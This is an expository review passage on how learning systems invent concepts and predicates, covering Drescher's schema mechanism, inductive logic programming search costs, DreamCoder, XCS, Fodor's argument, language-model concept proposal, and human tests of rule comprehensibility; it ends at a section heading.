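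The program controls a simulated robot with a body, one hand and a movable gaze, in a world of seven by seven cells. It has ten basic actions, such as moving the hand left or closing it. About 140 on/off sensors, called *items*, report things like "the hand is closed" or "something is visible in this part of the view". The program is not told what any item means or which actions affect it. The world contains two objects, and each moves to a new position about once every 200 steps.

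A *schema* is Drescher's form of transition rule, written as context, action and result. For example:

```
touching on the left / grasp / holding something
```

This schema predicts that if something is touching the left side of the hand, closing the hand will grip it. Each schema also has a reliability, which is how often the result has followed when the context held and the robot took the action. The program never deletes a schema for being wrong, so a sticking lock would lower the reliability of the rule about the key without removing it.

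There are too many possible schemas to test them all. With 140 items, there are more than 10⁶⁶ possible contexts for every action and result, because a context can require each item to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. Drescher's solution, *marginal attribution*, finds the result first and then the context.

The program starts with a blank schema for each action. For every item, it compares how often the item switches on after that action with how often it switches on after other actions. This lets it detect even rare results of an action. For example, closing the hand seldom leaves the robot holding something, because there is usually nothing to hold. But the robot ends up holding something even less often after other actions, so the program creates a schema in which closing the hand leads to holding something.

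This new schema is unreliable, so the program looks for conditions that improve it. For each item, it compares how often the schema succeeds when the item is on beforehand with how often it succeeds when the item is off. Grasping works much better when something is touching the left of the hand, so the program makes a new schema with that item in the context. It can repeat this step to add more conditions.

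Chance could make an irrelevant item look important. To guard against this, Ramstad's version keeps a counter for each item, which moves two points when a trial supports a connection and three points back when a trial contradicts it. The program creates a new schema only when a counter reaches 15. It alternates between the cases it is comparing, such as trials with the item on and trials with it off, so that a long run of one case does not distort the count. When the program counts how often something happens without the action, it also ignores changes that a reliable schema already predicted.

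### A concept for something out of sight

Some schemas stay unreliable no matter what the program adds to their context. Suppose a schema predicts that turning the gaze to a certain place will bring an object into view. The object moves among four positions, so the schema works about a quarter of the time, and the robot can't tell where the object is from what it perceives before turning its gaze.

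But the successes come in runs. If the robot has just seen the object there and looks again ten steps later, there is about a 95% chance that the object hasn't moved. Drescher's program looks for schemas that are unreliable overall but tend to work again soon after they have worked once. When it finds one, it creates a *synthetic item*, which means "this schema would succeed if I tried it now". A person would read this as "the object is over there", which can be true while the robot is looking elsewhere.

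No sensor reports the value of a synthetic item, so the program has to keep track of it. The best evidence comes from trying the schema, which switches the item on if it succeeds and off if it fails. Other schemas can provide indirect evidence, for example if a reliable one predicts that the item will come on. With no new evidence, the program keeps the last value for as long as that value has lasted on average, and then marks the item as unknown.

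Drescher set out the idea in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I.* (1980), before there was a program. He calls the new item a "dummy" at first because it stands for whatever unknown condition makes the schema work. It gains meaning as the program learns clues to when the condition holds. He also saw that an action can reveal a state without causing it. For example, opening a ringing box reveals a bell but doesn't put it there. He proposed a test to tell the two cases apart. If the program already represented the item as off, the action probably caused the change. If it represented the item's state as uncertain, the action may only have revealed something that was already true, and whatever came before the action, such as the ringing, could be a clue. Drescher found his proposed methods for handling synthetic items unconvincing and expected to revise them.

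Drescher's full program started with unlabelled sensors and ran for about a day on a machine with thousands of processors. According to Ramstad's summary, it learned to grasp objects, to move its hand and gaze from place to place, and to touch what it saw. It also created synthetic items that together worked as a map of where the robot could touch or see something. Some schemas connected the two senses. For example, one predicted that if there was something to touch at a certain place, looking there would make it visible. Descriptions such as "map" are a person's interpretation of many separate items.

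Ramstad ran his own version of Drescher's system 20 times. He sorted Drescher's results into 22 categories, tested 12 of them and confirmed 11. In all 20 runs, the robot learned that grasping closes the hand, and in 18 it learned that it helps to have something touching the left side first. In nine runs, it learned that the hand is more likely to end up closed if it was open before the grasp, which few people would think to look for. The simulated hand opens by itself after three steps, so a hand that is already closed may open just as the robot tries to close it.

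The ten untested categories include all of Drescher's results about synthetic items. Those items depend on actions that the program builds itself, such as moving the hand to a given place from anywhere, and Ramstad had not finished implementing such actions. His runs therefore support the account of how the program links actions to results, but not the claim that it learned about unseen objects.

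The program's schemas are easy to read one at a time, but there are too many of them. Eighteen of Ramstad's runs ended early because they ran out of room under limits of 3,600 schemas and 200 combinations of items. There are so many partly because schemas have no variables. The rule "If you look left, what you see shifts right" needs a separate schema for each position in the view, whereas the lava agent covers every cell with one rule. Covering all four directions takes 80 such schemas, and an average run found 41 of them.

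### When an action changes the hidden state

A hidden state is harder to track if the agent's own actions change it. *Schema Learning* (Holmes and Isbell, 2004) tested Drescher's method on a small problem called *flip*, which has a hidden state and an action that does nothing. An agent cannot solve *flip* by remembering a fixed number of recent steps, because it might have done nothing in all of them.

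Drescher's method made wrong predictions 43% of the time on this problem, compared with 40% without synthetic items, so the invented concepts made its predictions slightly worse. This happened because the method kept a value for its average duration, even after the value had changed.

Holmes and Isbell made two main changes. Their program creates a synthetic item for any schema that is still unreliable after the search for conditions, whether or not its successes come in runs. It also learns to predict synthetic items just as it predicts ordinary sensors. Each time the robot tries the original schema, the outcome reveals what the item's value was just before. The program can then look back to find which action led to that value. With these changes, the average error on flip fell to 2%, and the program eventually made no errors. Without synthetic items, the improved program was wrong 33% of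 the time. On another problem, in which the hidden state changed partly at random, synthetic items made almost no difference.

A learner can sometimes recover concepts without observing any states. Gösgens (2026) describes earlier results with an algorithm called SIFT, which learns a world's predicates using only sequences of actions that could be carried out. In the grid, it might learn that an agent can open the door only after picking up the key. But the results assume that the world exactly follows a set of standard planning rules, and Gösgens considers the approach not yet practical enough.

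A delay makes the problem even harder. Suppose the left room of the grid has a switch, and pressing it lowers a bridge over lava in the right room three steps later, where the agent can't see it. None of these papers includes this exact puzzle, but we can work out roughly what each system would do.

The lava agent would fail even if it could see the bridge. The bridge would come down while the agent was doing something else, such as stepping left, so the agent might conclude that stepping left lowers bridges. The next step left would disprove that. If the switch stayed visibly pressed, the agent could try the rule "when the switch is pressed, the bridge comes down", but it would delete that rule too, because the rule predicts the change too early. No combination of the visible facts distinguishes one step after the press from two. Silver's method has the same limitation, since its predicates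 also depend only on the current state. Both could succeed if a person added a timer to the state, because "the timer has run out" is an ordinary shorthand concept.

Drescher's program could create a synthetic item meaning "the bridge is down", because looking into the right room sometimes reveals a bridge and sometimes doesn't, and the result usually stays the same for a while. But it would not learn what lowers the bridge, since it links an action only to changes that appear at the next step.

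The method of Holmes and Isbell could in principle represent the whole process, using a chain of hidden-state concepts that count down to the change:

```
press:               ->  due_in_2
wait:  due_in_2      ->  due_in_1
wait:  due_in_1      ->  bridge_down
look:  bridge_down   ->  sees_bridge
```

The program would have to discover this chain backwards. It would first invent `bridge_down` to explain why looking sometimes works, then `due_in_1` to explain why waiting sometimes leads to `bridge_down`, and so on back to the switch. It can check each concept only by testing the next one, so an agent acting at random would need to press, wait twice and then look, and repeat that sequence many times. It would also need separate schemas for every other action it might take while time passes. A delay of fifty steps would require about fifty concepts. Holmes and Isbell assume that effects appear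 at the next step, and they list actions with longer-lasting effects among the cases their program still needs to handle.

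## Why earlier learning systems rarely produced general concepts

The lava agent and Drescher's program are unusual. Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine published a method for predicate invention in 1988, and ILP researchers have often called predicate invention a major challenge since then. But Cropper and Dumančić note that most ILP systems still can't do it, including the classic systems Progol, TILDE and Aleph. Users of those systems had to think of the useful concepts beforehand and write them into the background knowledge.

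### The cost of searching for concepts

An ILP system has to find the right combination of conditions among a great many wrong ones. Suppose the background knowledge contains ten two-place predicates, such as `adjacent(A,B)`, and a rule may use four variables. Any of the four variables can fill either place, so there are 16 ways to write each predicate and 160 possible literals. A rule with five conditions uses five of them:

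```
C(160,5) = 820,384,032
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n when the order doesn't matter. The count includes some rules that differ only in the names of their variables.

Now suppose that three of the five conditions together express a useful two-place concept. If the learner already had that concept as an eleventh predicate, there would be 176 literals, but the rule would need only three conditions:

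```
C(176,3) = 893,200
```

That is over 900 times fewer candidates. The learner still has to find the definition of the concept, which consists of three of the original 160 literals:

```
C(160,3) = 669,920
```

If it could find the definition first and then the rule, it would have about 1.6 million candidates to test in total. Usually it can't, because, as with "parent", it has no examples of the concept. The only way to test a definition is to see whether some rule that uses it fits the examples of something else, so the learner has to try every definition with every rule:

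```
893,200 x 669,920 = about 598 billion
```

This is about 730 times as many as in the search for the long rule, so a learner that tries every possibility would do better to write out all five conditions without using concepts.

Inventing a concept is worthwhile if the learner can test it separately, so that the work of the two searches is added rather than multiplied, or if the learner can reuse it. With these numbers, the learner would have to use the concept in about 730 more rules to save as much work as the joint search required.

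No practical system tries everything. Metagol, an ILP system from the 2010s, uses rule templates like those of the lava agent. One of them is `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`. The template fixes the variables, so the learner only has to choose predicates for Q and R. With ten predicates there are 100 choices, compared with 12,720 ways to pick any two of the 160 literals. The template also forces Metagol to invent predicates, since it allows only two conditions per rule. To remove the first four items of a list using `tail`, which removes one, Metagol learns this program:

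```
f(A,B)    :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
```

But people have to write the templates, and if they leave out one that the solution needs, Metagol can't find the solution at all.

A later version of Metagol works through a set of tasks, starting with those that need only one rule. It adds the solutions to its background knowledge, then tries the remaining tasks with two rules, and so on. Each concept it learns has its own examples, which avoids the multiplication. But the vocabulary keeps growing. With 100 predicates instead of ten, there are 1,600 literals, and even a rule with three conditions has 681 million candidates, almost as many as the five-condition rule had at the start. Cropper and Dumančić describe a successor, Forgetgol, that deletes learned programs as well as adding them, but doing that well requires a way to identify which concepts are worth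 keeping.

### Deciding which concepts are worth keeping

A learner can easily invent concepts, since it can name any two conditions that occur together. Early ILP methods created predicates for whatever several formulas had in common, or for the differences between them. According to *Theory reconstruction* (Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel, 2016), these methods tended to produce too many predicates, many of them useless.

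Douglas Lenat tried to solve this problem in the 1970s with AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and altered their definitions to make new ones. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), AM used hand-written heuristics to rate how interesting each concept was, for instance by how many examples it had or whether it was linked to concepts with high ratings. The ratings determined what AM explored next. It went from sets to numbers, then to prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

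These results caused a long dispute. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalls that AM made superintelligent machines seem close, but that none followed. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published account didn't match the program, which made it hard to tell how much of AM's success came from the heuristics. The machine-learning researcher Dietterich accepted that AM's behaviour was new and interesting, but called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures.

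In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered. Heuristics that work for sets are not much help in judging ideas about numbers. They also concluded that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code, and small changes to such code often happen to produce another meaningful piece of mathematics. If they are right, Lenat's choice of notation made many good concepts easy to find.

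Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts too, so that it could revise them. Simon Colton's HR later improved the measures of interest and discarded conjectures that a theorem prover could settle easily. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) credits HR with the concept of integers whose number of divisors is a perfect square, which an encyclopedia of number sequences accepted. But people still decided what counted as interesting.

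Compression offers a measure that depends less on taste. A concept is worth keeping if it makes everything the learner has written shorter, including the definition of the concept itself. Suppose a definition has k conditions and the learner uses the concept n times. Each use replaces k literals with one, and the definition adds k literals plus its own head:

```
literals saved = n x (k - 1) - (k + 1)
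```

Defining a concept with three conditions makes the program two literals longer if the concept is used once, leaves the length unchanged if it is used twice, and saves two literals if it is used three times. A preference for shorter programs therefore excludes most of the useless concepts, because a learner has few occasions to use them.

The best-known system based on this idea is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020. It learns to write short programs for a collection of tasks, such as editing lists or drawing pictures, by repeating three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve the tasks. Then it looks for pieces that the solutions share and adds them to its library as new functions if this makes the library and solutions shorter combined. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, using the tasks it has solved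 and problems it generates.

Two programs can do the same thing without having any text in common, so DreamCoder also compares the many equivalent ways of writing each solution. This can reveal a shared piece that was not visible in the originals. New functions can use older ones. For list problems, DreamCoder built a function for finding the largest item, used it to define the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. The sorting program would be far too long for DreamCoder to find if it were written with only the functions it started with. The neural network also reduces the problem of a growing vocabulary by directing the search to the few functions likely to matter.

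ILP researchers use similar measures. Cropper and Dumančić describe Knorf, which rewrites a learned program with new predicates and cuts its number of literals by half or more. The system in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) applies a fixed penalty for each predicate it invents and a further penalty for some ways of using it.

*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) introduces POPPI, a system that tries shorter programs first and uses each failure to narrow the search. If a program misses a positive example, adding conditions can't help, so POPPI rules out all more specific versions. If it covers a counterexample, POPPI rules out all more general versions. POPPI needs no templates and infers how many arguments an invented predicate should have.

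In one test, the task was to learn a program that moves a robot right a given number of times, up to 24, starting with only the predicate `right`, which moves it one step. For 16 steps, POPPI can learn a program with two rules. One defines a new predicate as four steps to the right, and the other uses that predicate four times in a row. This program has 10 literals, whereas a single rule with all the steps would have 17. POPPI did much better than POPPER, the same system without predicate invention, on this task and on a second that involved finding an item at a given position in a list. Cropper and Morel had designed both tasks to favour invention.

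They also tested whether invention makes learning slower or less accurate where it shouldn't help, using ten programming puzzles. POPPI solved them nearly as reliably as POPPER, with at least 98% accuracy on each. The largest slowdown was on a puzzle about finding duplicates, which took 91 seconds instead of 48. On the others the difference was nine seconds or less. With the templates it was given, Metagol scored 50% on seven of the ten, no better than guessing.

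So predicate invention can take less computation than testing all 598 billion combinations would. But these were small programs with at most three rules, and POPPI still wastes time testing programs that are equivalent to ones it has already rejected. For example, after rejecting a two-step move followed by two single steps because it doesn't go far enough, it will also test a single step, then the two-step move, then another single step.

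The robot's concept, "four steps to the right", is useful for moving 16 steps, but few people would call it general. Compression finds whatever shortens the solutions to the current tasks, so general concepts emerge only if people set tasks varied enough to require them.

### When reward favours rules that are too broad

A short rule can also be too general. Learning classifier systems, which John Holland developed in the 1970s, show how an agent that learns from reward can come to prefer such rules.

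In a classifier system, each rule has a condition and an action. The condition has one symbol for each on/off sensor: 1, 0, or `#`, which matches either value. The more `#` symbols a condition contains, the more situations it covers. In the traditional design, each rule also has a *strength*, an estimate of the reward that follows from using it. The system uses strength to choose its actions and to decide which rules to copy, with small changes, and which to delete.

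In an invented case where this goes wrong, the agent is at the locked door and has the key half the time. Pushing the door earns 1,000 with the key and nothing without it. If the agent doesn't have the key, going back to look for it earns 300.

| Rule | Average reward | Average error if the rule predicts that reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the door: push | 500 | 500 |
| At the door with the key: push | 1,000 | 0 |
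| At the door without the key: push | 0 | 0 |
| At the door without the key: go back | 300 | 0 |

When the agent has no key, the first rule assigns 500 to pushing and the last assigns 300 to going back, so the agent pushes a locked door. The first rule also applies twice as often as the others, so the system has more chances to copy it. Over time, its copies can displace the rule that would have prevented the mistake.

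Stewart Wilson's XCS, introduced in 1995, copies rules for their accuracy instead. Each rule predicts a reward and keeps track of its average error. In the version most people use, a rule with an error below some small threshold has an accuracy of 1, and above the threshold accuracy falls steeply:

```
accuracy = 0.1 x (error / threshold)^-5
```

With a threshold of 10, the broad rule at the door has an accuracy of about 0.0000000003, so it has almost no chance of being copied and almost no influence on what the agent does. The rule "without the key, push" does well because it correctly predicts a reward of zero. The rules therefore show a reader what the agent expects from actions it avoids as well as from those it takes.

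Selecting rules by accuracy alone might produce a separate rule for every situation. To prevent this, XCS copies only rules that apply to the current situation. If two rules are equally accurate, the broader one applies more often and so has more chances to be copied. The system therefore tends towards the broadest rules that are still accurate. Wilson tested this on a puzzle with six inputs, in which the first two determine which of the other four is the answer. XCS found rules such as `01#1##`, which specifies the three inputs that matter and allows any value (`#`) for the rest.

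XCS can only make rules as general as its notation allows. Suppose an agent has eight sensors and should act when the first four match the last four. A person could explain this in one sentence, but XCS needs 16 separate rules, one for each way the two halves can match, because no pattern of 1, 0 and `#` can express that two sensors have the same value. In 2014, Muhammad Iqbal, Will Browne and Mengjie Zhang gave XCS richer conditions, built from small logical expressions that it could reuse on larger problems, and it solved a version of Wilson's puzzle with 135 inputs.

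### Fodor's argument against learning new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this sort of limit applies to every learner. In his view, nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express. He was writing about people, but the argument would also cover machines that learn by testing hypotheses. He first published it in 1975 and summarised it 30 years later at a symposium, whose transcript is the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). The original version has three premises:

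1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
2. A learner needs concepts to state its hypotheses, so it can't learn a primitive concept (one that doesn't consist of other concepts) in this way. The hypothesis would have to contain the concept already.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts.

The lava agent illustrates the second premise. If its designers had left out the predicate `is_lava`, the agent could not have considered the hypothesis that lava kills it, because no combination of walls, directions and positions means "lava". It could have listed the cells where it died, but the list would be useless on a new map.

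Fodor supported the third premise by pointing out that attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms nearly always fail. He concluded that if people can't learn primitive concepts and most concepts are primitive, then even the concept of a carburettor must in some sense be innate (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025, *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*).

Fodor later decided that he didn't need the third premise. If you can think about something as a bachelor, he argued, you have the concept of a bachelor. To test the hypothesis that "bachelor" means "unmarried man", you have to think about unmarried men, so you have the concept before you test anything. If this argument is right, nobody learns any concept, whether or not it has a definition. Fodor added that this doesn't prove that concepts are innate, because people might acquire them by some process other than learning.

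One reply is that being able to form a concept differs from having it ready for use. Rule and Piantadosi find this idea in Fodor's own work from 1981, where he suggested that a mind might hold a combination of concepts only as a hypothesis, and make it available to memory and reasoning once the evidence supported it. This describes predicate invention well. The definition of a useful concept starts as one of 669,920 candidates the system could write down, and after learning it is a predicate that any rule can use. Fodor's argument shows that the candidate was always possible, but a learner that has picked it out can do things it couldn't do before.

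Other critics reject the premise that learning a concept means testing hypotheses. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf counts as learning any lasting improvement in how a mind works that a psychological process produces in response to the environment. Someone who practises telling similar shapes apart, for example, gets better at it without confirming any hypothesis about them. At the symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued that babies form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in simpler terms. Their idea of an animal is roughly something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Mandler's theory removes hypothesis testing but keeps a fixed starting vocabulary, because it builds these descriptions from about 16 innate notions of space and movement.

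The argument also applies to neural networks. They don't use explicitly stated hypotheses, but Rule and Piantadosi point out that a network's structure determines in advance every function its weights could produce. Even Drescher's synthetic items, which no combination of sensors can define, all follow a pattern that he built in: "this schema would succeed if I tried it now".

In their reply, Rule and Piantadosi accept much of this. They think people probably have no theoretical expressive power left to gain, just as writing a program in Python doesn't let Python express anything it couldn't before. But people have limited time and memory, and new concepts change what they can do within those limits. Similarly, in the search for a five-condition rule, the invented concept adds nothing to what the learner could express in principle, but it makes the rule over 900 times easier to find.

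This seems right, so Fodor's argument does little to explain why early systems produced so few general concepts, because it applies equally to systems that succeeded. It is more useful as a warning about the starting vocabulary. If designers leave out something like lava, a better search method cannot make up for it. Weiskopf notes that programmers typically give a learning program all the vocabulary it needs for its observations and hypotheses.

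### Learning to recognise concepts in images

People had to choose the vocabulary for early systems and also handle grounding, because ILP systems work from lists of facts such as `is_lava(cell7)`, while a robot receives images.

In Andreoni and colleagues' Concept-Grounded World Models, people supply the rules and a neural network learns to connect the concepts in those rules to images. Given an image of the grid, the network scores each cell between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as 0.9 for lava. It learns from only a few yes-or-no labels for each attempt as a whole, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, without labels showing which cells contain lava.

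The rules make up for the missing labels. During training, the network's scores have to agree with the available labels and obey fixed constraints, for example that the agent is never inside a wall. The rules also use the scores for one image to calculate what should happen next, and the result has to match the network's scores for the following image. If the network mistakes a wall for empty floor, the rules will predict a move that doesn't happen. Another part of the training stops the scores from settling near 0 or 1 too early.

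With only 50 recorded attempts, the network recognised the concepts almost perfectly. Andreoni and colleagues compared it with LeWorldModel, a neural system that learns its own internal description of the environment and how to predict changes. For a single image, they could read the concepts from that description just as accurately, but only after training a separate model on the correct answers. LeWorldModel's predictions also became less accurate further into the future. When the door began to open and shut at every step, the concept-based model solved 94.9% of the test problems, compared with 7.2% for LeWorldModel.

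The last comparison mainly shows the value of having the rules. People rewrote the concept-based model's rules to describe the new door, while LeWorldModel received no information about the change. People also had to supply a complete set of rules and name every concept in advance, because the network has a fixed output for each concept. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic and that each image shows everything relevant.

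ILP systems learn rules from known facts, whereas this system is given the rules and learns to recognize the facts in images. Learning both at once is much harder, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong reading of the image. If a network labels lava as "wall" and the system learns the rule that walls kill, its predictions will be correct. Andreoni and colleagues want to learn missing rules from data, but they warn that weaker knowledge may let the network satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts.

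### Language models as a source of concepts

Language models can suggest concepts because their training text describes so many. *Genesis* (2024), about a project to automate biology research, states without qualification that language models solve the predicate invention problem. The system in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) uses several language-model agents to read raw text, choose a set of predicates and turn the text into facts for an ILP system.

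Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, tested whether language models can also find concepts that are not in the data. They disguised nine types of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush, as trains. Each card became a railway car, with its suit as a shape and its rank as a load number. The background knowledge described only the individual cars, and the ILP system Aleph learned none of the nine concepts by itself. It could not define a pair because it had no way to require that the two cards be distinct.

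In ADVENT, a language model sees five examples and two counterexamples and writes new predicates in the logic programming language Prolog. Prolog runs each predicate on a sample of examples, and the model can use the results to revise its proposal, for up to three rounds. Aleph then looks for a rule that uses the new predicates. For one pair, a model wrote this definition, shown here in poker terms:

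```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :- exist_card(H,C1), exist_card(H,C2),
                         C1 \= C2, rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
```

The sign `\=` means "is not the same as". Across seven language models, the system found the correct rule in 58% of trials without checking, 73% when the model criticised its own proposals, and 80% when Prolog checked them. For one model, self-criticism lowered the rate from 62% to 49%.

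The system also keeps successful concepts for later tasks. Its definition of a straight, for example, uses `has_duplicate_rank` to exclude hands with repeated ranks. Access to earlier concepts raised the success rate for straight flushes from 63% to 94%, but lowered it from 100% to 91% for plain flushes, which need only one simple concept. Irrelevant concepts reduce a language model's performance too, though much less than they slow down an exhaustive search.

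These results are promising but narrow. Aleph can't invent predicates, so comparing language models with it doesn't show whether they invent predicates better than Metagol or POPPI. Yu and colleagues checked that a model didn't recognise the disguised game, but ideas like "two things have the same number" and "these numbers are consecutive" are common in all kinds of text. The models may have selected familiar concepts that fit the data, which is useful but easier than finding an unfamiliar one. The examples also allowed rules that were too general. The rule for one pair is just `has_duplicate_rank`, which is also true of a full house, but it counted as correct because the counterexamples for each hand came only from lower-ranked hands.

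King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, cites this experiment and takes a more cautious view than *Genesis*. He thinks language models greatly improve the prospects for predicate invention, because they can propose meaningful names and definitions where older methods often produced predicates that nobody could interpret. But he describes the claim that they solve the problem as a research programme, not a finished result. Logical checks can show that a new predicate is consistent with the premises and explains the examples, but not that it matches a real regularity in nature. For that, King says, a concept has to support correct predictions and survive experiments.

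### Which obstacles have eased and which have moved

Search is now less of an obstacle, at least for small programs, because learners can rule out many candidates after each failure and build on concepts they already have. Compression gives them a workable criterion for choosing which concepts to keep. XCS largely solved the problem of overly broad rules being rewarded, within the limits of its notation.

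Programmers once had to think of the useful concepts themselves, but now a language model can often suggest them from what people have written. Concepts are therefore easy to propose, and more of the work is testing them. Language models help less in an environment that nobody has written about, where the useful concepts may not have names yet.

The problem of perception has changed least. A neural network can learn to recognise lava if people supply the rules, and inductive logic programming (ILP) can learn rules from facts that people supply. An agent that starts with only images still has to learn to recognise objects and work out the rules at the same time.

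## What makes a rule readable: length, names and tests with people

A person can read every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Rules can therefore be hard to understand even if they are "readable" in the sense used so far, which is that they are written in logic, code or English instead of stored in network weights. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A system meets the *weak* standard if its predictions improve as it sees more data. To meet the *strong* standard, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. The *ultra-strong* standard adds that people who read what the system has learned must then do better at the task than they would by studying the data alone.

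Most machine learning today meets only the weak standard, while ILP aims for the strong one. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, were the first to try to show that a system met the ultra-strong standard. They thought the main obstacle was the lack of a way to measure how well people understand a set of rules, so they proposed one.

### Testing whether people understand a rule

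Their definition of comprehensibility works like a reading test at school. It is the average accuracy with which a given group of people can classify new cases after studying a program briefly and without looking at it again. A question might look like this:

```
father(tom,ann).
mother(ann,leo).

p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).

Is p(tom,leo) true?
```

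The answer is yes, because `p` means "grandparent" and Tom is the father of Leo's mother, Ann. But the test measures whether people can apply a rule, which is not quite the same as knowing what it means. A careful reader could reach the same answer by substituting names for letters, without noticing that the rules are about grandparents.

The first experiment tested whether familiar names and invented predicates help people understand rules. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog. Each student saw definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, all under the name `p`, and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw rules containing the words `mother` and `father`, while others saw `q1` and `q2` instead, with two-letter codes replacing the names of the family members. Two of each student's four definitions used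 an extra predicate, `p1`, meaning "parent". Some students had to suggest a name for `p` before answering the questions, and others afterwards.

Familiar names helped, but having to think of a name first did not, which surprised the researchers. The extra predicate seemed to help only with great-grandparent, which takes eight rules without it, and only among students who saw the anonymous names and answered the questions before naming anything. With the predicate, those students got about 1.6 more of the seven questions right (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence, especially since an effect could have turned up in any of several combinations. Learners such as DreamCoder keep a concept because it makes their programs shorter, and this result gives little reason to think that shorter programs are also easier to read.

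Length was a poor guide to difficulty in another way too. The students did worst on "ancestor", which takes only two rules if "parent" is available:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Y).
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p(Z,Y).
```

The second rule uses `p` to define `p`, so the reader has to imagine applying it again and again. Only 32 of the 78 students named this concept correctly. Wrong names tended to be too broad, such as "related", whereas those for "grandparent" were often too narrow, such as "grandfather".

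Students who found the right name for a definition also answered more questions about it correctly. Knowing the name may have helped them, but Muggleton and colleagues point out that students who were better at working through the rules may also have been more likely to find the name. The benefit of familiar names is also hard to interpret, because someone who sees `mother` and `father` can answer many questions from what they know about families, without relying much on the rules. The test was also easier than the definition of comprehensibility requires, because the students saw the rules again when the questions began.

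### Rules that teach and rules that harm

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong standard directly. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about an invented chemistry, and Metagol learned rules for it from a few examples. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rule themselves from the same examples. Thirteen of those 22 wrote something down, and one got it right.

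| Group | When tested | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule (21 students, without the one who succeeded) | Before seeing Metagol's rules | 1.76 |
| The same 21 students | After seeing them | 5.24 |
| Saw Metagol's rules from the start (21 students) | After seeing them | 4.33 |

Practice may explain some of the first group's improvement, since these students took the test twice. But the second group took it only once and still scored far above 1.76. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 could be due to chance.

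The score of 1.76 is suspiciously low, however, because guessing on the five true-or-false questions out of seven would earn about 2.5 points. Many students had probably given up and left questions unanswered or marked them "don't know". More time or a better reason to try might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also covered only one concept, and all the students had a good background in Prolog. Still, it shows that rules from a machine can teach people a relation that nearly all of them failed to find in the data.

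Rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) had people learn a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with or without explanations based on machine-learned rules. The explanations helped if the rules were simple enough to take in and if applying them took less mental effort than working out a move from scratch. When the rules did not meet these conditions, people who received explanations did worse than people who learned by themselves, even though the rules were true.

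### Tracing a policy by hand

Most research on readable policies does not include tests like these. A recent exception is Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, which tested 50 people on a policy for the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. A neural network had learned to play the game, and the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions in this tree are about 16 numbers, called F1 to F16, that a neural network calculates from the screen. Here is how the tree chooses an action in one state:

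```
Is F13 at most 0.81?    F13 is 6.81     no
Is F7 at most 1.97?     F7 is 0.00      yes
Is F11 at most 20.08?   F11 is 11.71    yes  ->  action 7
```

Each participant received the tree and four states, worked out which action the tree would choose in each, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study supports this only weakly. They chart the answers but do not state an overall accuracy. No participant worked with a different kind of model, so there is nothing to compare the tree with. A high trust rating would show only that people found the tree convincing, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating that as evidence of faithfulness.

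The four questions don't seem to fit the tree either. Each gives values for Features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree first tests F13. Participants would have had to assume that any missing value was zero to get past this step. Most of the values are also in the thousands, far larger than those in the example above.

Even with better questions, a perfect score would not show that someone understood the agent. The task requires only comparing pairs of numbers, so they could answer everything correctly without knowing what F13 measures or whether the agent is chasing a ghost or fleeing one. The researchers also had a language model explain the example in English, but it only restated the trace, saying that the agent chose action 7 because F13 was above its threshold while F7 and F11 were below theirs.

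The same method gives a more useful result for *LunarLander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, because the tree's questions are about physical quantities:

```
Is vertical velocity at most -0.05?   it is -0.58    yes
Is rotation speed at most 0.02?       it is -0.05    yes
Is vertical velocity at most -0.1?    it is -0.58    yes  ->  fire main engine
```

This trace is the same length as the other one, but most people can see that the engine fires to slow the craft's fall. They can also criticise the trace, for instance by asking why this branch of the simplified tree never checks the craft's height. This tree is easier to understand only because its numbers have known meanings.

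### Replacing readers with measurements

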